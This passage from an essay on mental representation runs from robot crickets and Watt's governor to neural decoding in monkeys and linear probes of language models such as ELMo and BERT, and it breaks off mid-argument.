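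Webb and Harrison, in *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, describe a version of the robot with a network of only four neurons, two on each side:

1. Each microphone drives an auditory neuron. The louder the sound on that side, the sooner and faster the neuron fires.
2. Each auditory neuron drives a motor neuron on the same side, which makes the robot turn that way.
3. The motor neuron needs input from more than one syllable of the song. If the syllables are too far apart, the effect of one fades before the next arrives.
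4. If the syllables are too close together, the auditory neuron has no time to recover between them, so it no longer marks clearly where each one starts.

The robot therefore turns reliably only towards songs with roughly the right rhythm. No part of it compares the song with a stored pattern or identifies the singer's species.

In *A simple latency-dependent spiking-neuron model of cricket phonotaxis*, Webb and Scutt (2000) gave their robot several tests that biologists had used on crickets. They varied the syllable rate, played the song from above with another sound from one side, and let the robot choose between songs. It behaved much like a cricket in every test except one with a split song, whose syllables alternate between two sides.

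The mechanism is enough to find a mate because, in the meadows where crickets live, hardly anything except a male of the right species makes a sound with that pitch and rhythm. A loudspeaker playing a recording will attract both the robot and a real female, so in a field full of loudspeakers the same circuit would no longer be enough.

Some neurons in Webb and Scutt's circuit resembled the "recognition neurons" that physiologists have reported in crickets. An experimenter recording from one could tell whether the right song was playing, but inside the robot the neuron's firing only contributes to a turn. We could describe its content as "a mate is on the left" or as "turn left", and nothing in the robot distinguishes the two. Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, calls such representations action-oriented because the response is built into them. The information they carry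 is easy to use for that one action but hard to use for anything else.

Webb's robot showed that an animal could find the right song without a separate recogniser, but later experiments suggest that real crickets work somewhat differently. Walking females turn towards individual sound pulses within 55 to 60 milliseconds, before their nervous systems could have assessed the rhythm of a whole chirp. They also seem to have a separate recogniser. *Neural circuit in the cricket brain detects the rhythm* (PsyPost, 2015) describes a circuit of five neurons that identifies the right song by matching a built-in delay to the gap between pulses.

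### The Watt governor

The most discussed example in this debate is James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine turning at a constant speed when the load or steam pressure changes. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms swing outwards. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

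In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), van Gelder contrasted Watt's steam engine governor with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The computational governor would need representations of speed and pressure. Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor has no representations, and suggested that minds may be more like Watt's governor than like computers.

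He described the arms with an equation:

d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, *n* is a gearing constant (so *n*ω is the speed of the spindle), *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is the friction in the hinges. The rotation pushes the arms out, gravity pulls them down and friction damps their movement. A further equation describes how the engine's speed depends on the valve, and therefore on the angle, so the angle and the engine's speed continuously affect each other.

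If the spindle turns at a constant speed, the arms settle where cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). The table gives the result for arms half a metre long, on Earth and on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong:

| Turns of the spindle per minute | Angle on Earth | Angle on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44° | 83° |
| 60 | 60° | 85° |
| 70 | 69° | 87° |

On Earth, then, someone who knew the angle of the settled arms could work out the speed. Van Gelder objected that this correlation holds only when the engine runs steadily. If the load suddenly drops and the spindle accelerates from 50 to 60 turns a minute, the arms lag behind and may briefly stay near 44°. He added that correlation is not enough for representation anyway, and that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. His deepest objection was that the angle and the speed determine each other all the time,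 and he thought this relationship was too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another.

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve uses it in place of the speed. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the speed into a form that the linkage could use. Engineers' explanation depends on the angle standing in for the speed, even if they never call it a representation. Bechtel agreed that correlation is not enough for representation, and said that there must also be a user. On this view, the lag is no objection, because a representation can be out of date and so briefly false. He also saw no reason why one thing could not represent another when each affects the other.

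He also quoted Allen Newell, a founder of classical AI, who held that X designates Y relative to a process if the process's behaviour depends on Y when it takes X as input. So even Newell defined what a symbol stands for partly in terms of the process that uses it.

Bechtel's reply deals well with the lag and mutual influence, but is less successful at showing what we gain by calling the angle a representation, since the equations already predict everything the governor does. His best argument is that the equations do not show why the arms are there. Someone who knew the equations but not what the angle was for could predict the governor's movements without understanding its design.

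The speed that the arm angle indicates depends on the environment. In lunar gravity the arms would reach 60° at only about 24 turns a minute, so a linkage adjusted on Earth would close the valve much too early. If the angle represents whatever speed it currently goes with, 60° on the Moon means 24 turns a minute. If its content depends on the conditions for which Watt designed the governor, as Millikan's appeal to Normal conditions would suggest, 60° still means 60 turns a minute, which is false on the Moon.

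Tonneau thinks van Gelder and Bechtel most likely disagree because they have different conceptions of representation. They may differ on whether something that is always present can be represented. The philosopher John Haugeland had defined a representation as standing in for something that is not always reliably present. The engine is always present to the governor, so the angle might not qualify under that definition. But Chemero (1999) observed that it is unclear whether van Gelder considered this part of the definition important.

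### Thinking about what is not there

Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in "Doing Without Representing?" (1994) that the governor is a poor model for the mind because the quantity it controls acts on it at every moment. They called some tasks "representation-hungry". One kind involves things that are absent, in the future or imaginary, such as next year's holiday. Another involves abstract properties. Someone picking out everything valuable in a house, for example, cannot rely on a shared shape or colour, because a ring, a painting and a signed letter have neither in common. In both cases, they claimed, something inside the thinker must stand in for what the senses cannot supply.

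In 1998 Clark distinguished two kinds of stand-in. A weak one carries information about its target and helps control behaviour. For example, a group of neurons in a rat's brain tracks which way the rat's head is pointing. A strong one can also guide suitable behaviour when its target is absent or does not exist. The angle of the governor's arms is at most a weak stand-in. Van Gelder's argument from mutual influence applies only where the target is present, so it could not show that people plan holidays without strong stand-ins.

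Van Gelder's supporters could answer that planning holidays is rare and that most intelligent behaviour consists of coping with what is in front of us. Clark replied with the example of reaching for an object. Signals about the arm's position take at least 200 milliseconds to become usable, but people correct their reach within the first 70 milliseconds. Engineers who face similar delays in chemical plants add an emulator, a circuit that uses the commands just issued to predict the feedback before it arrives. Some evidence suggests that the brain does the same.

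Rick Grush conjectured that the brain also runs its emulator while the body is still, which would allow people to imagine moving. This could explain why mental rehearsal improves performance in sport, and why the cerebellum, generally considered a motor area, is active during imagery. If Grush is right, the ability to think about absent things developed from the mechanisms for dealing with present ones. Some closely coupled behaviour would also already rely on strong stand-ins, because the emulator's prediction guides the hand before feedback arrives.

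In *Beyond the Flesh*, Clark (2005) found the argument he had made with Toribio "less compelling than I once believed". He thought they had confused reasoning about something absent with reasoning that uses nothing present. For example, a carpenter planning a barn door can lay a small stick on a rough drawing to try out the position of a strut. The door does not exist yet, but the carpenter still reasons about it by looking, moving the stick and looking again.

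Such aids work only for someone who can treat them as standing for something else. Judy DeLoache let two- and three-year-olds watch her hide a toy in a model of a room, then asked them to find a larger toy in the same place in the real room. They did better with a picture than with the model, and better with the model when it was behind glass. DeLoache proposed that the more a child can do with the model as an object, the harder it is for the child to use the model as a symbol.

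Clark's revision weakens the case that stand-ins for absent things must be internal, but not the case that stand-ins are needed, since the drawing is itself a representation. It also leaves a role for the brain. The children who failed had the model in front of them, so they probably lacked a way to relate it to the room.

### Length that shows number

People also arrange the things they are working on so that the arrangement carries information. *The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) describes a cook preparing a large salad. She cut tomatoes, mushrooms and peppers into thin slices and laid each kind out in a row. Then she placed the slices around the edge of an oval platter she had never used before. She wanted to spread each ingredient evenly, without running out of tomatoes halfway round.

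The cook glanced at the rows to see how much of each ingredient remained, instead of counting the slices and measuring the platter. People judge length more easily and reliably than area or volume, so they can tell how many slices are left better from a row than from a heap. Kirsh described the cook as using length to encode number.

The cook's rows of ingredients are a vehicle outside her head. She made them for a purpose, and they can mislead her. If someone spread the tomato slices further apart while her back was turned, the row would look as if it held more tomatoes than it did. How explicit the information is depends on her eyes as much as on the rows. For a machine that weighed the ingredients, a heap would be just as good. Kirsh adds that how well an arrangement carries information generally depends on the memory and skills of the person using it. An expert chess player, for example,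 can remember far more of a position after one glance than a novice can after many.

In another of his examples, a man on a diet had to serve three quarters of his daily allowance of two thirds of a cup of cottage cheese. He measured out two thirds of a cup, shaped it into a circle, marked a cross on it and removed one quarter. He could have multiplied the fractions to get half a cup, but with his method he never needed a representation of the number one half, either in his head or on the counter.

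The people Kirsh mentions who can recall a telephone number only with the phone in their hand are a harder case. The phone might only help them retrieve a number stored entirely in the brain, as a smell can bring back a memory. But suppose someone remembers the number as a pattern of finger movements that includes "top left, centre, bottom right". These movements give 1, 5, 9 on a phone but 7, 5, 3 on a calculator, which has 7, 8 and 9 in the top row. The digits then depend on both the pattern and the keypad, much as the address in Cummins's example depended on both the directions and the streets.

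A simple way to tell these possibilities apart is to change the object and see whether the person retrieves different information or just finds it harder to retrieve any. If a keypad were scrambled, someone who remembers finger movements would dial a wrong number, while someone who remembers the digits would still dial the right one, but more slowly.

Groups can also distribute information this way. Clark cites Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, in which each crew member watches for a few conditions and makes a few changes to a shared workspace. The crew and their instruments together work out the ship's position. Whether we say that the environment holds part of the representation depends on what we count as the system, because the chart is outside each sailor but inside the navigation team. This is the problem of where one consumer ends and the next begins, on a larger scale.

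### Whether a gene can code for a trait

Biologists have a similar problem when they say that a gene codes for a trait, as they often do, because no gene produces a trait alone. People who inherit two faulty copies of a certain gene cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most protein. On an ordinary diet they develop severe intellectual disabilities, but a diet low in phenylalanine from soon after birth largely prevents this. Since the outcome also depends on the diet, it is unclear why only the gene should be said to code for it.

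*Genic representation* (1999), by Michael Wheeler and Clark, used genes as a model for brain states. Work on robots and bodies had suggested that much intelligent action comes from interactions among brain, body and surroundings, which seemed to leave no special role for inner representations. Genes also produce their effects only through interactions, yet biologists still find it useful to say what they code for. For both genes and brain states, Wheeler and Clark proposed holding fixed the normal ecological context, meaning the surroundings in which genes or states of that kind normally operate, and asking what the gene or state contributes there.

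This reply is the strongest one for anyone who thinks content survives dependence on the environment. A recipe produces a cake only if there is an oven and the cook can read, yet it is still a recipe for a cake. A computer program does nothing without a machine to run it. If dependence on background conditions were enough to remove content, nothing would have any, including the sentences that state the objection. The objector must also explain why this particular kind of dependence matters.

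But the reply shows only that interaction with the environment does not rule out genes representing traits. Something also has to distinguish the gene from the background, and carrying information is not enough. In many turtles, nest temperature determines whether an egg becomes male or female, so it carries information about sex much as chromosomes do in people, yet hardly anyone would say that the temperature codes for sex.

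In *Do genes code for traits?*, Wheeler requires an adequate account of coding to imply that genes are the only causes of development that represent. That seems too strict, because it rules out in advance that an animal could inherit representations in some other way. In *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations*, Shea (2011) argues that the special role of genes is to carry inherited representations, and that some but not all other factors share this role.

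What a gene codes for also depends on which consumer we consider. The cell's protein-making machinery reads a gene three units at a time, and each triplet either specifies an amino acid or marks where to stop. For this consumer, the gene specifies a protein and nothing about behaviour or body shape. The same problem came up with the signals of single neurons. To say that a gene codes for a trait, one has to find a larger system that uses the gene or rely on the gene's evolutionary history.

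The appeal to a normal context works less well if the context keeps changing. Imagine a plant that has two versions of a gene:

| | Warm ground | Cold ground |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | Tall | Short |
| Version B | Short | Tall |

If the plant's ancestors nearly always grew in warm ground, we can say version A codes for tallness. If they grew equally often in warm and cold ground, A codes at most for "tall if warm, short if cold". With ten such conditions, each present or absent, a full description of what A does could need 1,024 entries. At some point, describing the whole system would be more informative than assigning a content to the gene.

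Wheeler (2001), in *Two threats to representation*, draws a similar line for brains. He requires the system to consist of parts that perform distinct subtasks and use one another's outputs. He also requires inner states to be arbitrary, in the sense that a physically different state could have done the same job if it carried the same information for the parts that use it. A system can meet these conditions even with a great deal of help from the environment, but not if what each part contributes changes drastically with context and from moment to moment. Wheeler hypothesized that the parts of nervous systems contribute more consistently than that.

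## Neuroscience since 2007: information that can be read and information that is used

A neuroscientist can record which neurons fire when a monkey sees a face, but the recording does not show what information the next group of neurons gets from this activity. Kirsh's measure of explicitness depends on how much processing those next neurons must do to get the information. Many researchers estimate this with a decoder, a model trained to predict something about the stimulus from the recorded activity. If a simple decoder succeeds, they call the information explicit. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) quotes a 2013 definition on which neurons explicitly represent a property if a linear combination (a weighted sum) of their activities is enough to read it out. Weighted sums also recovered John and Mary from Smolensky's grids.

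### Tangled objects

This way of thinking has been especially influential in research on how the brain recognises objects. People can recognise a friend's face in a fraction of a second, even though the face rarely casts the same image on the retina twice. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) asked why this is hard. About a million cells carry signals out of the eye. If we treat their firing rates as coordinates, each glimpse of a face is one point in a space with a million dimensions. As the face turns or comes closer, the point moves over a curved surface, and each face has its own surface.

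The two surfaces do not normally touch, so the retina carries the information about whose face it is. But DiCarlo and Cox called this information "badly formatted" and compared the surfaces to two sheets of paper crumpled together. A weighted sum with a threshold can only make a flat cut through the space, and no flat cut puts one whole surface on each side.

An imaginary retina with four cells in a ring has the same problem. One object always lights two neighbouring cells, another always lights two opposite cells, and either can appear in any position.

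| Object | Cells it may light | Pair detectors that fire |
|---|---|---|
| Near pair | 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 1 | One |
| Far pair | 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | None |

A linear decoder gives each cell a weight and adds up the weights of the lit cells to get a score. The near pair lights each cell twice across its four positions, and the far pair lights each cell once across its two positions, so both have an average score of half the total of the four weights. Because the averages are equal, no choice of weights and threshold can separate all the near pairs from all the far pairs.

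We can add a second layer of four cells, each of which fires only when two particular neighbours are both lit. A near pair always makes one of these pair detectors fire and a far pair never does, so their summed activity distinguishes the objects. The second layer adds no information and even loses some, because it responds the same way to both positions of the far pair.

In monkeys and people, visual signals pass from the primary visual cortex (V1) through several areas to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo and Cox reported that linear decoders could accurately identify an object's category from about 200 IT neurons in a monkey, within 300 milliseconds of the image appearing and despite changes in the object's position and size. More powerful decoders did little better. The same linear decoders failed on an equally large population of simulated V1 neurons, which suggests that the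 areas between V1 and IT convert category information into a form that linear decoders can read, although this inference depends on the simulation's accuracy.

The IT neurons can be sensitive to more than identity. DiCarlo and Cox simulated 500 of them, each responding less strongly as a face turned away from the neuron's preferred angle. One set of weights could still separate the two faces, and other weights could recover the angle. The same pattern of activity can therefore make several things explicit if different readers use different weights.

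DiCarlo and Cox also noted that one could describe the whole process as a single, very complicated decision applied directly to the retina's signals. They considered the difference largely a matter of terminology, but preferred to describe the process as a series of representations because this fits the brain's anatomy. So even here, one has to choose where the representation ends and the process that uses it begins.

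### One neuron's worth of work

A linear decoder works roughly like the textbook model of a neuron, which weights each input by the strength of its connection, adds up the weighted inputs, and fires if the total is high enough. So if a linear decoder can read something from a population of neurons, a single neuron with the right connections could read it in one step. In Kirsh's terms, the reader is one idealised neuron and the permitted work is one step.

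It also explains why researchers distrust more powerful decoders for this purpose. A flexible enough decoder could recover a face from the retina's signals by performing the visual system's computations itself, so its success would be little evidence of what the next neurons could do with those signals.

Baker and colleagues point out that linear decoders may be too weak to stand in for real neurons, which can do more than add up their inputs. In the ring example, a single neuron whose branches each detected a different neighbouring pair could perform the computation of both layers. Linear decoders may also be too strong, because they can draw on every neuron in the recording, whereas a real neuron is connected to relatively few.

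Smolensky's grids show why the number of connections matters. A reader needs a connection to only one unit to get one of John's two numbers from the separate grid, but to two units to get one from the mixed grid. A linear decoder connected to all four units does equally well with either grid, so its performance doesn't reveal this difference.

Engineers build devices that read signals from the brain to move a cursor or an artificial limb. In these devices, the decoder is part of a new consumer of the signals rather than a stand-in for an existing one. Ritchie and colleagues observe that these engineers care little whether their decoders resemble anything in the brain. If a complicated decoder moves the arm better, there is no reason to insist on a weighted sum.

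### The retina and the encrypted file

Baker and colleagues sort the ways scientists talk about representation into three levels. The levels build on their four questions about a state, which concern its information, usefulness, format and actual use.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It carries information | The state varies with the stimulus |
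| 2 | The information is useful for a goal, in a usable format, or both | A simple decoder can read it |
| 3 | The system uses it | Changing the state changes behaviour or later processing |

A higher level is not meant to be better. Someone who learns a foreign phrase only by sound stores something that has little effect on how they respond to speakers of the language, but it may become useful once they learn the language. It would not count as a representation at Level 3, but Level 2 gives us a way to explain why it is worth having. The first two levels are also easier to establish. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when thinking about representation and which they used in publications. Some used a lower level in publications than in their thinking, and nobody used a higher one. The poll was informal, but it suggests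 that some researchers care about use and settle for evidence of a lower level.

The retina represents faces at Level 1. Whether it does so at Level 2 depends on the system reading it. The rest of a person's visual system is a highly specialised decoder for that person's retina, so the retina arguably represents objects for its owner but not for an eavesdropper with limited computing power. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its original contents only for people who have the key and the means to decrypt it.

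The comparison needs some care because the file raises a question about content as well as one about work. If you encrypt the PIN 4071 by adding the secret key 2385 digit by digit, without carrying, you get 6356. Subtracting the key in the same way gives 4071 back. But subtracting 5124 would give 1232, and every other four-digit number also has a key that would produce it from 6356. The PIN that 6356 stands for therefore depends on the key or the file's history as well as the digits. Someone who thinks that causes fix content can say that the file still encodes 4071 after everybody has lost the key, because that is the number you encrypted.

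The eavesdropper on the retina lacks computing power and a suitable method, rather than secret information. In 2007 DiCarlo and Cox wrote that nobody had yet built a machine that could recognise objects robustly in the real world. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* appeared seven years later, and its title states the result. It seems better to say that retinal signals carried the same information about the same things throughout those years, and that computers became able to extract it. If the signals represent objects only for those who can decode them, they may have started to represent objects for computers during that time, without any change in anyone's eyes.

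Even "for its owner" is ambiguous. A person recognises a face without effort, but only because the visual system has done a lot of work. If the reader is V1, the retina does not make the face explicit. If the reader is the whole person, whether it does depends on whether we count the work done inside the visual system. Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as whatever it feeds into that performs the task, which may be a brain area, an animal or an outsider. This definition does not imply a little person inside the head who looks at the signals. It allows a state to have several users, so we have to specify the task before asking how usable the state is.

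### Moving dots and electric currents

An experimenter can test whether a brain uses a signal by changing the signal and seeing what happens. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe a series of such experiments on the middle temporal area (MT) of rhesus monkeys in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*. More than 90% of the neurons in this area respond selectively to a direction of motion, and neurons that prefer the same direction lie together in columns.

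The monkeys watched a patch of dots in which some moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest appeared at random. They had to report the direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if they were right. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together.

After damage to a small part of MT, the monkeys needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction of motion in the affected half of the visual field. They did as well as before in the other half, and could still judge the orientation of stripes. However, a monkey with a small lesion recovered within a week, and even after complete damage to MT on one side, the permanent deficit was smaller than the initial one, so other areas must be able to partly compensate for the loss of MT.

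This did not show what MT contributes, because it might have supplied a general boost to another area that carried the important signals. Newsome and colleagues recorded from 60 neurons while two monkeys did the task. They calculated how well an observer could do by comparing each neuron's spikes with those of an imaginary partner that preferred the opposite direction. For 76% of the neurons, the share of dots that this observer needed was within a factor of two of what the monkey needed. The signals were good enough to explain the monkeys' performance, but this did not prove that the monkeys relied on them.

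In the final test, the experimenters added signals. On half of the trials, they passed a tiny current through an electrode in MT while the dots were moving, which excited neurons that preferred similar directions. They did this at 62 sites in three monkeys and found a significant effect at 30. At 29 of these, the current pushed the monkey's judgements towards the direction that the neurons preferred. In one experiment the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots move in that direction, and in another, an extra 20.1%. At two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, the current pushed judgements in opposite directions.

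The evidence favours attributing to the stimulated neurons a content about motion, rather than a command to look towards one of the lights. The direction and length of the eye movements varied from experiment to experiment, with no consistent link to the direction of motion. The effect of the current also shrank or disappeared when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover. Nichols and Newsome (2002), in *Middle temporal visual area microstimulation influences veridical judgments of motion direction*, later let monkeys report any direction instead of choosing between two, and stimulation still affected their reports. In the robot cricket, by contrast, nothing distinguished "a mate is on the left" from "turn left".

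The experiments are a problem for the view that a state represents whatever causes it. An electrode caused the extra spikes, so on that view the spikes correctly represented an electrode. It is more natural to say that they misrepresented the dots. Millikan's and Neander's theories both allow this because they rely on what the neurons are supposed to do.

### Direction signals that two monkeys ignored

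Stimulation had no significant effect at about half of the sites. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, found a likely reason. Most MT neurons respond to depth as well as direction, through small differences between the two eyes' images. Some patches of MT are strongly selective for depth and others only weakly.

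The experimenters stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys. All the sites were strongly selective for direction, and they placed the dots at a depth that suited each site. The monkeys had to report only the direction, so depth was irrelevant to the task. The last column gives the share of dots that had to move together for each monkey to judge the direction reliably without stimulation.

| Monkey | Sites | Correlation between depth selectivity and the effect of stimulation | Dots needed |
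|---|---|---|---|
| S | 38 | −0.69 | 21.5% |
| T | 36 | −0.52 | 22.8% |
| R | 28 | −0.03 | 16.1% |

In monkeys S and T, stimulation had much less effect at sites strongly selective for depth. At one weakly selective site in monkey S, its effect was equivalent to that of 38.7% of the dots, while at a strongly selective site it had no detectable effect. Stimulation shifted monkey R's judgements at both kinds of site.

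A decoder could probably have read direction about as well from the depth-selective sites as from the others. DeAngelis and Newsome had not measured full direction tuning at each stimulated site, but in 571 other recordings from MT they found almost no relation between how selective neurons were for depth and for direction. Two of the monkeys seem to have made little use of the direction information at the depth-selective sites, although it was in an easily readable format. Monkey R did use it, and needed fewer dots, perhaps because it drew on more neurons.

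After monkey T learned to judge depth, the pattern reversed, and stimulation affected its judgements mainly at the depth-selective sites. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* reports that neurons coding for both direction and depth played a causal role when two monkeys judged which way a transparent cylinder made of dots was rotating, a task that requires the two kinds of information together. Whether a brain uses the direction signal at a given site can therefore depend on the task and on the individual animal.

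If a signal represents direction only when the animal uses it in the task at hand, then depth-selective sites represented direction in monkey R but hardly at all in the other two monkeys. This seems an unattractive result for such similar brains. A theory that bases representation on function can avoid it, because a signal that helps monkeys see motion in other circumstances keeps that function even when a monkey ignores it in the laboratory. But this would require evidence about those other circumstances, which an experiment with a single task cannot supply.

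Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, suggest that some neurons "echo" information that later stages do not use to guide perception. When every dot that is dark in one eye's image is bright in the other's, some neurons in the visual cortex still respond consistently to the difference in position between the images, but the viewer does not see coherent depth.

### What decoding can support

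Ritchie and colleagues argue that successful decoding is, on its own, poor evidence of what a brain area represents. They call the opposite assumption the "decoder's dictum" and reconstruct the reasoning behind it roughly as follows:

1. If a decoder can tell two stimuli apart from a pattern of activity, the pattern carries information about the difference.
2. A pattern represents the information it carries if the information is in a format that the brain can use.
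3. Linear decoders read patterns in much the same way as the brain does.
4. Whatever a linear decoder can read from a pattern is therefore something that the pattern represents.

They object mainly to the third step. A linear decoder may be as simple as a neuron, but it is also "greedy", because training makes it use any difference that separates the stimuli. That difference may be one the brain ignores, or an accident of the measurement.

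Most of their examples come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen caused by neural activity. In one experiment they describe, decoders identified the direction of motion from V1 with 86% accuracy and from MT with only 65%, even though most neurons in MT are selective for direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are. A failure to decode can also mislead. In some areas of the monkey brain, an fMRI decoder could not tell which face the animal was seeing, although recordings from single neurons there showed that they carried this information strongly.

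Decoding may also fail to reveal a representation's format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which the binary form of numbers stood in for the brain's code, and their decimal features stood in for a researcher's description of the stimulus. The simulation recovered the binary form from the decimal features because the two notations are systematically related. Someone who saw only the successful result might wrongly conclude that the code was decimal.

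Comparing decoding with behaviour helps show which information the brain uses. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which people classified shapes during fMRI scans. A decoder could identify a shape's category from activity in early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly. It could do so from activity in a later area, the lateral occipital cortex, only when the answer was correct. This suggests that only the information in the later area guided the answers. But a signal can predict behaviour without being in a form the brain can use directly, as when later areas must first transform the information an early area supplies.

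Ritchie and colleagues therefore want decoding to be combined with a psychological model of how people use the information. For example, the further a pattern of activity lies from a decoder's boundary between two categories, the clearer the case should be and the faster people should respond. Experiments have found this relationship. It is better evidence about format than decoding accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation, and Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that it settles what the brain represents.

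Defenders of decoding can reply that the fMRI examples are the most favourable ones for the critics, because fMRI measures blood oxygen, which no neuron reads. The IT decoder used the firing of individual neurons, the kind of signal that other neurons do receive. Its success shows that a fairly simple reader could extract the category, and its failure on simulated V1 activity helps explain why the brain needs the areas in between. Baker and colleagues call this a "how possibly" explanation, meaning that it identifies a way the system could work. Such an explanation can be tested, because a decoder of the specified kind may fail to find the information.

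Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, argues that anything that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world, because there are far too many possible inputs to memorise a response to each. A greyscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are more possible images of that size than atoms in the universe. This is a good reason to expect brains to contain such states, but it does not show that the states a decoder finds are the ones the brain uses.

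The more modest reply is better, and the three monkeys show its limits. A decoder that read direction from the depth-selective sites would have found information that a monkey's brain can use, since monkey R used it. But the decoder could not have shown that monkeys S and T largely ignored that information.

### Prism glasses

A person wearing prism glasses may reach to the left for a cup that is on the right. Baker and colleagues suggest that the fault could lie in how the brain uses the visual state rather than in the state itself. On this account, the information about the cup's position is still there in a usable format, but the reaching system does not turn it into the right movement.

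A researcher could train a decoder on the wearer's brain activity and the cup's true position. The decoder would learn that the pattern that used to occur when the cup was on the left now occurs when it is on the right, and it would make few mistakes. The wearer's reaching system learned from years of ordinary vision and still responds to the pattern as if the cup were on the left. If the pattern's content depends on what it occurs with now, the pattern is accurate and the reaching system misuses it. But the pattern is false if its content depends on the conditions in which the reaching system learned, and the reach is then the right response to it.

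Other cases are easier to diagnose. When a current in MT changed a monkey's judgement, the error began in the state, because the experimenters altered the signal but not the processes that read it. Monkeys S and T ignored good direction signals, so any resulting mistakes came from a failure to use them.

People who wear such glasses can learn to reach accurately with enough practice. This might happen because their visual patterns change or because the reaching system learns to respond differently to the same patterns. Recordings from before and after practice could help distinguish these explanations. If the patterns stayed the same, then on a theory like Millikan's they could have acquired a new content for the reaching system. They might keep their old content for another consumer, such as the system that controls speech, if the wearer still described the cup as on the left.

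## Machine learning since 2016: how the choice of decoder decides what is found

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial neural network exactly and run the network on as many inputs as they like. This avoids the measurement problems of brain scans, but they must still choose how powerful a decoder to use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, were among the first to train a separate linear decoder on each layer of a network. They called these decoders "probes", still the usual name in machine learning.

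The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as whether a picture contains a lion, and collect inputs labelled with the right answer.
2. Run the finished network on these inputs and record the activations in one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
3. Train the decoder on most of these recordings. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights so that the right answers get higher probabilities.
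4. Test the decoder on the remaining recordings, and repeat for the other layers.

If the decoder does well in the test, researchers usually conclude that the layer represents the property. Baker and colleagues point out that using a linear decoder involves assumptions about which information is relevant and which format is usable.

Alain and Bengio tried the method on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each layer works only from the output of earlier layers, so no layer can add information about the photograph. Yet linear decoders chose the wrong category 94% of the time after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the sixteenth. They explained this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the numbers in its image file. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from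 the photograph.

A good decoder score does not show that training put the information in a readable format. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the decoder's error from 8% to 2%.

### Random labels as a test of the decoder

A decoder that labels words as nouns or verbs might read the label from the network's state, or it might just recognise each word and memorise its usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a decoder can do by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition and "the" as a verb. A decoder can learn these labels only by memorising the one for each word. They called this a control task, and defined a decoder's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus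 its accuracy on the random ones.

They used states from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and 45 parts of speech:

| Decoder | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real labels but by 21.6 points on the random ones, so that decoder's score on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo. Alain and Bengio had compared decoders to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

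Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to represent something better. The linear decoder was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a decoder that partly relies on memory.

However, simple decoders can miss information. On the task of finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on, a decoder with a hidden layer got 92.3% right and a simpler one got 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some of ELMo's information about sentence structure was not available to the simpler decoder.

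### The case for the strongest decoder

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should use the most accurate decoder they can train. They thought the aim was to measure mutual information, which is how much the state reduces uncertainty about the label. Any decoder gives a lower bound on it, and a better decoder gives a tighter bound. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a decoder has found the structure in the state or "just learned the task". They also asked why anyone should penalise memorisation, since people learn the words of a language partly by memorising them.

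Their argument has an awkward consequence, which they proved for BERT, another language model from 2018:

1. BERT almost certainly never gives two different sentences exactly the same states.
2. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore recover the sentence from the states.
3. Whatever the sentence reveals about its grammar, the states must reveal too, and they cannot reveal more, because BERT computed them from the sentence.

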